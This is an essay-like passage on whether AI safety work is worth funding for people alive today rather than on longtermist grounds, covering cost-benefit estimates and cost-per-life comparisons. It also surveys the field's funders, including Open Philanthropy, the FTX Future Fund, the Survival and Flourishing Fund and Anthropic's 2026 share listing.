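Some critics object that we cannot predict even the direction of our effects on the far future. Going shopping today may delay a stranger by a few seconds, change when they conceive a child, and so change who is alive in every later century. One of those people might be a tyrant. Greaves and MacAskill think such effects need not influence our decisions, because we have no more reason to expect a tyrant if we go shopping than if we stay at home, and the possibilities therefore cancel out in expectation.

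Possible good and bad effects do not cancel out when there are real reasons to expect both. Safety research might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also make AI systems reliable enough for companies to deploy them sooner, or reassure governments that would otherwise have stopped a dangerous project. Arel thinks that a sizable minority of work on existential risk, and possibly most of it, does more harm than good.

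The expected value of safety work depends heavily on the balance between its chances of helping and of doing harm. On the restricted estimate, $100 of successful safety work is worth 100 lives. Suppose a project has some probability of having this effect and otherwise does equal harm. If the probability is 60 per cent, $100 saves 20 lives in expectation. If it is 45 per cent, $100 loses 10. Someone who thinks any figure between 45 and 60 per cent is reasonable cannot tell whether the donation is hundreds of times better than malaria nets or much worse than wasting the money. Assuming a larger future does not settle the question, since it multiplies the harm as well as the benefit.

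Greaves and MacAskill reply that it would be too pessimistic to insist that AI safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. This seems right for the field as a whole, because people who try to make something safer usually have some success, but it is a weaker defence of any particular grant. They also consider representing a person's beliefs by a range of probabilities, with one option counting as better only if it does better under every probability in the range. They doubt that any reasonable range would include figures low enough for AI safety to rank below malaria nets, but they are less confident of this than of the claim about a single best estimate.

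People may also be overlooking considerations that nobody has thought of. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a longtermist in the Middle Ages, who would have missed the enormous value of bringing about the scientific revolution earlier and might have supported spreading Christianity by force. People today may be making errors just as large. They answer that people can only choose rationally among the options and possibilities they are aware of, with some allowance for the rest. By that standard the medieval longtermist could have been rational, but his choices could still have harmed people.

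Giving to malaria nets does not by itself avoid the problem, because saving a child from malaria also has indirect effects that may last for centuries. Greaves and MacAskill leave these effects out of their figure of 0.025 lives, and nobody knows whether they are good on balance. If cluelessness about the far future prevents us from judging AI safety, it also prevents us from judging nets, unless we are justified in ignoring distant effects that we cannot predict. Most people do ignore them, and this seems sensible because saving a child's life is clearly good.

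Greaves and MacAskill suggest that the money could also pay for research into which actions help, or go into a fund to be spent when a good opportunity appears. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, and two centuries later Boston's gift had grown to almost $5 million and Philadelphia's to $2.3 million. Research could reduce a donor's uncertainty about AI if the answers come in time to act on them. A fund that takes two centuries to grow would be little use against a danger that many AI safety researchers expect within a decade or two.

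## The case for AI safety without longtermism

Someone who gives no weight to future generations can still want to prevent an AI catastrophe, because a danger that may arrive within a decade or two threatens people already alive. Ordinary government accounting gives a rough idea of how strong that reason is. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley 2024) explains that US agencies price small reductions in the risk of death by asking people what they would pay for them, or by observing how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and $11.8 million was the Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021.

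Suppose that a programme lowers the risk of human extinction by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. For 340 million Americans, the benefit is

340,000,000 × 0.00001 = 3,400 lives

3,400 × $11.8 million = about $40 billion

or $118 for each American. Greaves and MacAskill thought that $1 billion of well-chosen safety spending would lower the risk by this much. If they are right, the benefit to living Americans alone is forty times the cost.

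The calculation assumes that someone can tell a programme that lowers the risk by one in 100,000 from one that does nothing, and nobody has measured an effect of this kind. It also assumes that the danger is close, since it does not discount later deaths, and that a price based on small risks to individuals still applies when everyone might die at once. However, it understates the benefit by leaving out the 96 per cent of the world's people who are not American. An official value of life can only be used to test whether a measure is worth its cost, and governments do not fund every measure that passes.

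### What governments should pay

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter at all. Their paper became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. When they wrote it, Shulman was an adviser to Open Philanthropy and Thornley was a philosopher at the Global Priorities Institute.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10 per cent from AI, 3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 5 per cent from full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the total is about 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent a decade if spread evenly. An American's chance of dying in one of these disasters within ten years is then about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

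Shulman and Thornley list measures such as vaccine prototypes, a network that tests waste water for new pathogens, arms-control work and AI safety research. They expect the whole list to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. To value this cautiously, they use the Department of Transportation's lowest figure of $7 million a life, put all the benefits at the end of the decade and discount them at 7 per cent a year:

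0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million × $7 million ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = about $650 billion

About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who were alive in 2025, so the measures would be worth their cost even if only those people benefited. At the main figure of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 per cent, a reduction of 0.5 points, which the paper treats as more realistic, would bring benefits more than twenty times the cost.

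The estimate of 0.1 percentage points is a judgment, like similar estimates in the longtermist literature. Shulman and Thornley defend it by claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of the possible worlds that fit our present evidence. On their cautious figures, the measures break even if they reduce the risk by about 0.06 points, which leaves some room for error, but not much.

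AI also accounts for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion package they itemise. Nearly all the rest goes on pandemics, where the evidence is better. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so reducing the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. No past disaster provides a similar check on AI spending. Still, by the same cautious method, $10 billion for AI safety would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

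### Where longtermism would demand more

Shulman and Thornley object that the longtermist argument "overshoots". Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate is that $100 of safety work saves 100 future lives. If each life is valued at $11.8 million, saving them would justify spending almost $1.2 billion. A government that valued future lives this way would therefore keep spending long after it had run out of good opportunities. It might pay researchers large salaries to abandon slightly risky technologies, or keep people in sealed colonies and train them to rebuild civilisation. It might cut pensions and medical care to fund this.

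Shulman and Thornley argue that no democratic government could adopt such a policy and stay in office, and that longtermists have moral reasons to respect what their fellow citizens want. Longtermists also have a practical reason, since people who suspect them of being willing to sacrifice the present generation once in power may refuse to cooperate even on measures that would benefit everyone. Shulman and Thornley therefore want longtermists to commit, in private as well as in public, to asking governments only for what cost-benefit analysis supports.

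They think the far future would lose little from this, because the best ways to reduce existential risk already pass the test and each further measure has less risk left to remove. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen escapes this decade, and a 10 per cent chance that an escape leads to existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1 per cent. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of an escape would remove half a percentage point. If a detection network has already halved the chance that an escape leads to catastrophe, the same laboratories would remove only a quarter of a point.

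This is a good argument for expecting diminishing returns, but it does not show how quickly they set in. The claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by "almost as much" as a longtermist policy is weakest for AI, where the most effective measure might also be one of the most expensive. Halting AI development for several decades could fail a cost-benefit test that counts only people alive today, because they would miss out on the benefits of AI, but easily pass a longtermist one.

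Cost-benefit analysis can take some account of people's concern for the future. When the US Justice Department assessed a rule on access to public buildings, it counted what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make the buildings accessible to those who do. Shulman and Thornley would likewise count what citizens would pay for the sake of future generations. Their main example is a refuge whose occupants could rebuild civilisation after a disaster. Refuges would save very few of the people alive today, but if Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for them, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year. Longtermists would be free to persuade people to pay more.

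### The argument over the pitch

In 2022 several effective altruists proposed that the movement should stop introducing AI risk through longtermism. One was Neel Nanda, who had recently joined Anthropic to work on AI safety. In *Simplify EA pitches to “holy shit, x-risk”* (2022), he thought two claims were enough to justify most of what the movement recommended: that AI has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and that biological threats have at least a 0.1 per cent chance. His own estimate for AI was 10 to 20 per cent. He was highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, cared more about people alive now than about distant generations, and did not really consider himself a longtermist, but he thought these views made no important difference to what he should do. He wanted to leave the moral philosophy until later because each disputed premise gives listeners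 another reason to stop agreeing.

Two months later, the blogger Scott Alexander made a similar case in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022). He wrote that for anyone under about 50, unaligned AI "might kill you and everyone you know". He thought longtermists and people who thought carefully about the next hundred years would rarely disagree in practice. To make them disagree, he had to invent a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1 per cent chance of preventing a war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, and only the loss of future generations favours trying to prevent the war. Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* likewise held that reducing existential risk seems important "even without big philosophy ideas".

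MacAskill, replying to Alexander, preferred to promote the goal rather than one means of reaching it. He worried that people who join only because they fear dying might lose interest if AI progress slows, or might decide that the chance of a vastly longer life is worth the risk and so want AI sooner. Bostrom's later model of the best launch date for existing people shows that the second worry was serious. MacAskill also feared that the simpler pitch would leave out futures in which alignment succeeds but the people in control make bad values permanent, which could happen without killing anyone. He cited tests by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, in which the educated public responded about equally well to both ideas. A commenter answered that anyone who is going to work on AI risk has to accept the arguments about AI anyway, so starting with longtermism can only make them harder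 to persuade.

Nanda's readers objected that a large danger gives people a reason to change careers only if they know how to reduce it, and many researchers think some safety work makes matters worse. Someone who already campaigns against factory farming could also agree that AI is important and neglected, but reply that farm animals are too.

### Comparing AI safety with other causes

In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, Lifland (2022) tested the case without longtermism by counting only present lives and estimating the cost of saving one, or of doing as much good by other means.

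| Work | Cost per present life saved, or equivalent |
|---|---|
| AI safety | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Preventing engineered pandemics | $1,000 |
| Preventing nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health, such as malaria nets | $4,500 |

Eli Lifland assumed that the risk from AI was 10 per cent and that spending $100 million a year for thirty years would remove 1 per cent of that risk. That is $3 billion for eight million lives, or $375 each. He thought the estimates were too rough to rank the causes clearly, and concluded that AI safety is about as good as the alternatives if future people are not counted. The estimate for animal causes depends heavily on how one compares animal suffering with human suffering.

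A commenter thought that even this was too favourable, because the first billion dollars would probably do ten to a hundred times as much good as later money. If the return falls tenfold, AI safety costs $3,750 per life saved, roughly the same as malaria nets, and if it falls a hundredfold, it costs $37,500, which is much worse. Another commenter pointed out that a catastrophe late in the century would kill mostly people who are not yet born, because many people alive today will have died by then.

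Alexander answered that ordinary people would not need calculations to choose between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages. But he also said his own view depended on the idea that human extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths", which is longtermist or close to it. Lifland replied that if this idea is a substantial part of why people care about existential risk, a pitch that leaves it out is to some extent intellectually dishonest.

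His argument is the stronger one for private donors. A government asks whether a measure's benefits to its citizens justify the cost, while an effective altruist asks whether the same money would do more good elsewhere. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, $1 billion of safety work removes 1 per cent of a 0.1 per cent risk from AI, which saves 80,000 living people in expectation. That is $12,500 each, about three times what malaria nets cost. With Ord's 10 per cent risk, the cost falls to $125. If the work is equally effective at other levels of risk, it saves living people more cheaply than nets once the risk exceeds about 0.3 per cent. A donor who rejects longtermism can therefore still put AI first, but has to be much more confident than a longtermist that the risk is large enough and that the work will reduce it.

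### Why shorter forecasts matter

The case based on people alive today also depends on when a catastrophe would happen. The table shows the present value of the $40 billion reduction calculated above, by the number of years until the catastrophe would otherwise happen, at two discount rates that US agencies have used.

| Years until the catastrophe | Value at 3% a year | Value at 7% a year |
|---|---|---|
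| 5 | $35 billion | $29 billion |
| 10 | $30 billion | $20 billion |
| 50 | $9 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 100 | $2 billion | $46 million |

At a discount rate of 7 per cent, a $1 billion programme that is an excellent investment against a danger ten years away would be a waste of money against the same danger a century away. A longtermist who does not discount future lives would consider the stakes almost the same in both cases.

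Forecasts have moved towards the top of the table. In a 2022 survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, AI researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. In the answers collected in December 2024, that date was 2042. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger estimated a chance of more than 10 per cent that AI causes extinction within a decade, which is about ten times the risk that Shulman and Thornley's method assigns to AI over the same period. If he is right, and safety work removes the same share of the larger risk, the work is worth about ten times as much to living people.

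Even donors with a long record of funding work on existential risk now appeal to people's own survival. Shapira, who helps to recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, quotes Jaan Tallinn as writing that "literally everyone under the age of 60 is personally at risk". In 2022, Alexander had put the cutoff at about 50, relying on a forecast that gave transformative AI an even chance of arriving by 2052, when people who were 50 in 2022 would be 80. By the same reasoning, Tallinn's cutoff implies a danger within about twenty years. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement does not mention future generations. Its signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

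Fear for her own life may make a researcher want the problem solved, but it gives her little reason to work on it herself. If she lowers the risk of human extinction from AI by one in ten million, the improvement in her own chance of survival is worth $1.18 at the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life. The same work saves 800 lives in expectation across the world. It makes sense for her to do it if she cares about those other people, or if a government pays her on their behalf.

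### Where the two cases part

The two cases differ over how much to spend and even more over delay, since a total utilitarian would wait far longer for a safer AGI than is good for people alive today.

Longtermists and people concerned mainly with those alive today also rank disasters differently. Ord thinks a full-scale nuclear war is fifty times as likely as a nuclear war from which humanity never recovers. A longtermist cares mainly about the rarer event, but for people alive today, a war that kills five billion is more than half as bad as extinction. Ord's figures imply 250 million expected deaths from nuclear war this century, and 800 million from AI if every AI catastrophe kills everyone. AI is therefore about three times as great a risk as nuclear war when measured by expected deaths, compared with a hundred times when measured by the chance of permanent catastrophe. The difference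 in expected deaths is smaller if some AI catastrophes leave people alive but disempowered. Nanda accepts this consequence and says that the collapse of civilisation matters to him whether or not it is permanent.

Many people share his attitude until they think about the long term. In a 2019 study by Schubert, Caviola and Faber that Shulman and Thornley describe, only 23 per cent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 per cent among those prompted to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when respondents were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

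Very unlikely dangers matter far less when only living people are counted. Bostrom's example of reducing the risk by one in a hundred million would save 80 living people in expectation, compared with the hundred million future lives he counted. At most about eight billion living people can die, so nobody can make up for a weak argument by naming a larger number of victims, which protects this case from Pascal's mugging. The same limit means that the case requires a substantial risk and work that measurably reduces it, whereas some longtermists would accept a remote possibility of each.

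### What motivates safety researchers

No survey seems to have asked safety researchers directly whether they do the work for people alive now or for future generations. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) comes closest. The company, which does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists not working on technical alignment. Only about a quarter of the effective altruists agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus. As a group, they rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk, although they expected others in the movement to put AI first.

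One explanation is that less committed members pulled the average down. Berg, who co-wrote the survey, replied that nearly everyone in the sample was highly engaged, since the survey was meant for people who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. But participants chose to answer a form posted on two online forums, so they may not represent the movement. The result is also weak evidence about the alignment researchers, who answered different questions about their field. They scored lower on compassion than the effective altruists, and about two-thirds of them supported pausing or slowing AI development, but both findings are compatible with caring mostly about the present or mostly about the future.

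A later poll, CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, is even less informative about motives. It collected opinions from a panel of 14 researchers and 1,444 votes from forum readers across 15 questions. Its questions were about priorities, such as whether the field neglects animal suffering. A reader noted that about five of the 14 researchers worked mainly on animals or digital minds.

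A few people have explained their own motives, which differ. Nanda works on AI safety and says that longtermism makes no important difference to what he does. In a discussion that Lifland cites, a participant named Howie wrote that he probably would not be working on existential risk if he knew the world would end in 1,000 years. He later asked people not to give that remark too much weight.

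## How longtermist donors paid for the field

Safety researchers have seldom explained why they do the work, but their funders often have. For most of the field's history, those funders were a handful of donors who had made fortunes in technology. Most of them feared what advanced AI might do, though only some appealed to the number of people who might live in the future.

### The first patrons

The Singularity Institute's first large donor was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. From December 2005 to February 2006 he matched other people's gifts to the Institute up to $100,000, about three times its balance at the end of 2004. He gave as the Institute's purpose was changing. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, date its turn from speeding up AGI to countering its dangers to 2005. Later in 2006 Thiel pledged $3.5 million to research on ageing. Together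 the gifts suggest that he was motivated more by transhumanist hopes for technology than by concern for distant generations, though a donor can have both motives.

Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped to build Skype, became interested in the subject through Yudkowsky's essays and met him in 2009. He gave to the Institute and helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute. In 2020 he pledged to give, each year for five years, at least the value of 20,000 units of the cryptocurrency ether at that year's lowest price. In 2023 the lowest price was about $1,190, so his minimum was $23.8 million, and he gave about $44 million. His stated reason has always been the danger from AI, and as his warning to everyone under 60 shows, he is not concerned only about future people.

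In January 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million through the Future of Life Institute. He said he agreed with leading AI researchers that safety was important, so he would fund research "aimed at keeping AI beneficial for humanity". According to GiveWell, the Institute invited proposals on how to prove that a program has the properties its designers want, how to keep control of a running system, who is liable when an autonomous vehicle causes harm, and what a society with few jobs should do. Someone with no interest in the far future could have funded all of this. That summer the Institute made its first 37 grants, worth about $7 million. About $1 million of that came from a couple who would soon outspend every other donor.

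### How Open Philanthropy came to AI

Cari Tuna left journalism in 2011 to give away the fortune that her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, had made as a co-founder of Facebook. According to Forbes India, she spent a year interviewing hundreds of experts, many of whom told her to follow her passions. She rejected that advice because she thought donors, who are mostly rich and healthy, would overlook the problems of people who are neither. She instead chose causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. The organisation that recommends nearly all of the couple's grants began as part of GiveWell, became independent in 2017 as Open Philanthropy, and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

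Its staff knew the arguments about AI and first wanted to understand why mainstream computer scientists had not engaged with them. They paused this inquiry when they heard that the Future of Life Institute was planning a conference on the subject, which they then attended. Many well-known researchers later signed an open letter on making AI robust and beneficial, which linked to a list of research priorities that included loss of control.

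GiveWell was unsure how much the signatures meant, but reasoned that they were a cause for concern either way. If the signers thought loss of control deserved research, their opinion was evidence that it did. If they had signed without thinking about it, the people best placed to examine the danger were failing to do so, and somebody else should prepare. The second argument is weaker, because inattention among experts shows that a problem is neglected but does not make it more likely to be real.

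In May 2016 Karnofsky wrote that there was at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. He made the subject a priority for that year. In September he listed AI among three issues on which he had changed his mind. He had told Yudkowsky in 2014 that AGI was overwhelmingly likely to turn out well, but he now took the danger much more seriously, as well as the chance that it was close. When he explained how to divide the budget, he made clear that he had not adopted Yudkowsky's view that the value of a galactic civilisation should decide what to do.

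### Splitting the budget between worldviews

That December Karnofsky set out a policy he called worldview diversification. He used "worldview" to mean a set of debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving over others, such as the belief that people alive now matter most, that farm animals count for nearly as much as people, or that the long-term future outweighs both. Under the policy, a funder puts substantial money behind each worldview that seems highly plausible and looks for the best grants by that worldview's standards.

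The policy differs sharply from maximising expected value. Suppose a donor with $100 million gives longtermism a 20 per cent chance of being right and thinks that, if it is, a dollar spent on AI does 4,000 times as much good as a dollar spent on malaria nets. The expected good from the AI dollar is then about 800 times greater, so a donor maximising expected value would give everything to AI until returns had fallen a very long way. A donor who diversifies might set aside $20 million for longtermist grants and divide the rest among other causes.

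Karnofsky gave several reasons for dividing money among worldviews. One was that spending on any one worldview has diminishing returns, and another was that an organisation with staff in many fields can change direction when the evidence changes. He also compared the worldviews to people who agree to share money before they know which of them will control it, because each prefers a guaranteed share to the risk of getting nothing. Like Bostrom's moral parliament, this bargain gives strong longtermists much less than they want.

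In January 2018 he expected longtermist causes eventually to receive at least half of the available capital. For years, though, most of the money went to other causes. Longterm Wiki cites a count that put AI safety at $336 million out of about $2.8 billion by 2024, or 12 per cent. Total longtermist giving was larger, because it also covered engineered pandemics, but the biggest share of the couple's money has gone to global health. Forbes India lists $308 million for the Malaria Consortium, $206 million for Evidence Action, which works on deworming and clean water, and $103 million for Helen Keller Intl, mostly for vitamin A. A health grant qualifies only if each dollar does as much good as giving $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

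Funding for global health is still growing too. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, committed $418 million in grants in 2025, and in *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) it expected to approach or pass $1 billion in 2026. Strong longtermists would have very little reason to pay for vitamin A supplements, so the donors who did most to fund AI safety are poor examples of them.

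### Grants to MIRI and OpenAI

Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI, of $500,000, in August 2016. Its staff said publicly that they had strong reservations about MIRI's mathematical research, but they thought the group had drawn attention to a real problem. In October 2017, after an outside machine-learning researcher had reviewed one of MIRI's results very favourably, Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million over three years. In April 2020 it gave $7.7 million over two years. According to the EA Forum entry on MIRI, Open Philanthropy's grants had passed $14.7 million in total by July 2022, compared with nearly $900,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $670,000 from Effective Altruism Funds.

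Other early grants were small and speculative. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger recalls giving $250,000 in 2019 to a summer programme that some students were running as a side project. The programme became one of the field's main training schemes.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, $30 million over three years, twice as much as MIRI received in total. Karnofsky also took a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected the benefits to come mainly from the partnership rather than from the extra research the money would fund. It also disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year the Amodeis founded Anthropic. It is hard to judge from outside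 whether his four years there made OpenAI safer. Open Philanthropy received no shares for the grant, and Forbes India reports that neither the couple who funded Open Philanthropy nor their foundation owns any part of OpenAI.

### Investing in the companies

Several donors bought shares in companies whose products they feared. Campos and Schiff call DeepMind the first AI company with the stated mission of building AGI. Yudkowsky introduced its founders to Thiel, who became its first investor, and Tallinn also invested. In May 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million, and Moskovitz took part.

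Tallinn has said he wanted to displace money from investors who did not care about safety, and to be able to raise concerns from inside. Anthropic's founders also argued that some dangers appear only in the most capable systems, so safety researchers need such systems to study, and a careful company has to stay near the frontier to provide them. The founders said at the start that they did not want to race ahead of others. An investor could also hope to make a profit and give it away.

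Critics argue that these investments sped up the race they were supposed to make safer. DeepMind's progress, and its sale to Google in 2014, helped persuade Musk and Altman that the world needed another laboratory, and they started OpenAI. Staff who distrusted OpenAI then left to start Anthropic. Each company began by promising to be more careful, but it also added a competitor. By February 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and it had revised its safety policy in a way many people saw as dropping a commitment to pause if the risks grew too high.

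The usual defence, that someone would have built these systems anyway, is stronger for later investments than for early ones. If other investors were ready to put in the same money, Tallinn's investment gave him a say in the company without speeding anything up. Otherwise, it may have made the company possible. Tuna told Forbes India that the couple backed the laboratories "before it was obvious that these [AI] labs would make money", which suggests that fewer other investors were willing to fund them in 2021 than now.

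An investment that sped up AGI could still reduce the danger if the company it created was careful enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and that the risk from AGI would have been 10 per cent if it had arrived without the extra competition. If the competition brings AGI forward by a year, the risk at launch is 0.10 ÷ 0.9, or 11.1 per cent. The careful company then has to cut the risk by a tenth, through its research or its example, to undo the harm. Nobody has measured either effect. In March 2023, less than two years after leading Anthropic's funding round, Tallinn signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

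Investors in AI companies who also fund outside scrutiny of those companies have a conflict of interest. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out that Tallinn is the main funder of SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies on safety, and that he is an observer on Anthropic's board. An Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its methods, and SaferAI publishes no policy on disclosing such conflicts. The newsletter acknowledges that SaferAI has downgraded companies three times, but objects to the arrangement whatever the ratings are. Tuna and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025 so that any large return would go to charity. The shares were worth an estimated $500 million that November.

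### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund, the most openly longtermist of the large donors, lasted nine months. Sam Bankman-Fried, who had become a billionaire by running the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched it through his foundation in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Beckstead, whose thesis had argued that shaping the far future matters most, ran it, and MacAskill advised it. The Fund said it would give at least $100 million in its first year and might give as much as $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety, defences against pandemics and many smaller ideas, partly through grants recommended by dozens of outsiders.

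In November 2022 customers tried to withdraw their money from FTX and found that much of it was gone. The Fund's staff resigned together and warned that it probably could not honour many of its promises. Some recipients had already hired people, and some later had to give money back. Effective Ventures, then the parent organisation of both 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to return almost $27 million to the bankrupt estate. Because the field now had less money available, Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments while it worked out how much more selective to be. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

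He had also invested early in Anthropic through FTX and his trading firm, Alameda Research, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. The stake cost about $500 million. FTX's estate sold it in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying the customers whose money he had taken.

AI safety still relies on one donor for most of its money, although Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for research on wild animals, says in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on a single donor.

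### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

Tallinn's money is a partial alternative. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million in its 2026 round, and it divides the money by a method called the S-process. Each evaluator draws a curve for every applicant, showing how much good another dollar would do given how much the applicant has already received. The evaluators then take turns giving money to the applicant for whom, by their own curves, the next dollar would do the most good.

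For example, an evaluator might value the first $100,000 for a laboratory at 10 points a dollar, the laboratory's next $100,000 at 4, and the first $100,000 for a policy group at 6. With $200,000 to give, she would give $100,000 to each. If another evaluator had already paid the laboratory's first $100,000, she would start with the policy group. The method lets people who disagree about what matters share the cost of projects they all like.

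In 2026 the process was under strain. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (thezvi), an evaluator who has taken part four times reports more than 200 applications, even after a first round of filtering. The Fund expects each evaluator to work about 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application. He found better projects than in earlier years and would have been happy for his choices to receive far more money than the round had available.

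Lightcone Commons, a new platform run by Oliver Habryka, uses the same method but lets evaluators ignore fields they do not know. It is open to any donor who gives at least $100,000 a year, and its first round was to distribute about $20 million. Habryka built it because he expected a lot of new money from staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, most of whom have never given away large sums and have little time to learn how.

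### What the field receives now

Coefficient Giving is now by far the largest donor. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives these figures for the money Coefficient Giving has committed.

| Year | AI safety, security and building the field | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million so far |

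In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. The growth surprised the people responsible for it. Berger had warned in March that giving on AI might not increase dramatically that year, because Coefficient Giving wanted to use its limited staff time to create organisations that could take more money later. By his figures, its funding for technical research alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread across more than 200 grants.

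The new grants are also much larger. The biggest is $160 million for Resolution, an alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their users, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to receive $68 million over three years. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator who proposes it. Twelve days after his first conversation with the staff, Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, got $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into safety work.

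Coefficient Giving cites two main reasons for the hurry. AI that transforms the world may arrive within a few years, and a wave of new donations may follow, so organisations need to grow now to use the money well. Neither reason is about future generations, so people who care only about their own lifetimes can accept both, as can longtermists.

The figures also complicate the old case for ranking AI first. In 2024 and 2025 Coefficient gave more than five times as much to AI as to biosecurity. Ord's estimates support giving AI at most three times as much, so if extra effort is equally useful in both fields and no other spending counts, the next dollar would do more good against pandemics. Coefficient can answer that the danger from AI is closer and that governments already spend on disease. Berger says the aim is for the last dollar in each fund to do about the same amount of good, but that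 rapid growth has made this less important than finding people to start ambitious projects.

A map published by critics of the field in October 2026 puts its total funding at $2.879 billion and attributes 71 per cent of that, about $2.04 billion, to Coefficient Giving. But the $336 million counted up to 2024, the $351 million for 2025 and the $1 billion expected in 2026 add up to about $1.7 billion. This sum is rough, because the older count may omit part of 2024 and the 2026 figure covers the whole year.

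Much of the difference is probably one of definition. The funder's yearly figures cover technical safety, security and building the field, while the map covers everyone concerned with AI risk, from laboratories that test AI systems to think tanks and campaigners. The map's total also combines many years of giving with promises that run for years to come. An earlier count by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, was similarly broad. Fortune (2025) reported that she counted more than $1 billion behind efforts to study or mitigate existential risk, and that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, used her work to accuse a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of manufacturing public distrust. The map gives a fair idea of how few donors the field has, but not of how much anyone spends on safety research or lobbying in a given year.

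### Anthropic's listing

Most of the expected new money depends on the price of AI companies' shares. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at an offer price that valued it at a record $1.5 trillion. Its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October, states the company's public purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

Anthropic's seven founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but the pledge does not bind them (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). About half of the company's 5,300 employees have promised shares too, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The company adds shares of its own, in some cases three for every one donated. Dagens PS, citing the Financial Times, says that more than 60 current and former employees have also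 pledged at least a tenth of their income through Giving What We Can. But many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, according to KSL.

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) also commits 5 per cent of the company to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholders' approval. It lets the board add 2 per cent for every 50 per cent by which the company's value rises above a set level. If the value rose 50 per cent above that level and the board agreed, the Fund would own 7 per cent of the company. Its holding would be worth 2.1 times as much as before (0.07 × 1.5 ÷ 0.05), so it would gain proportionally more than an ordinary shareholder.

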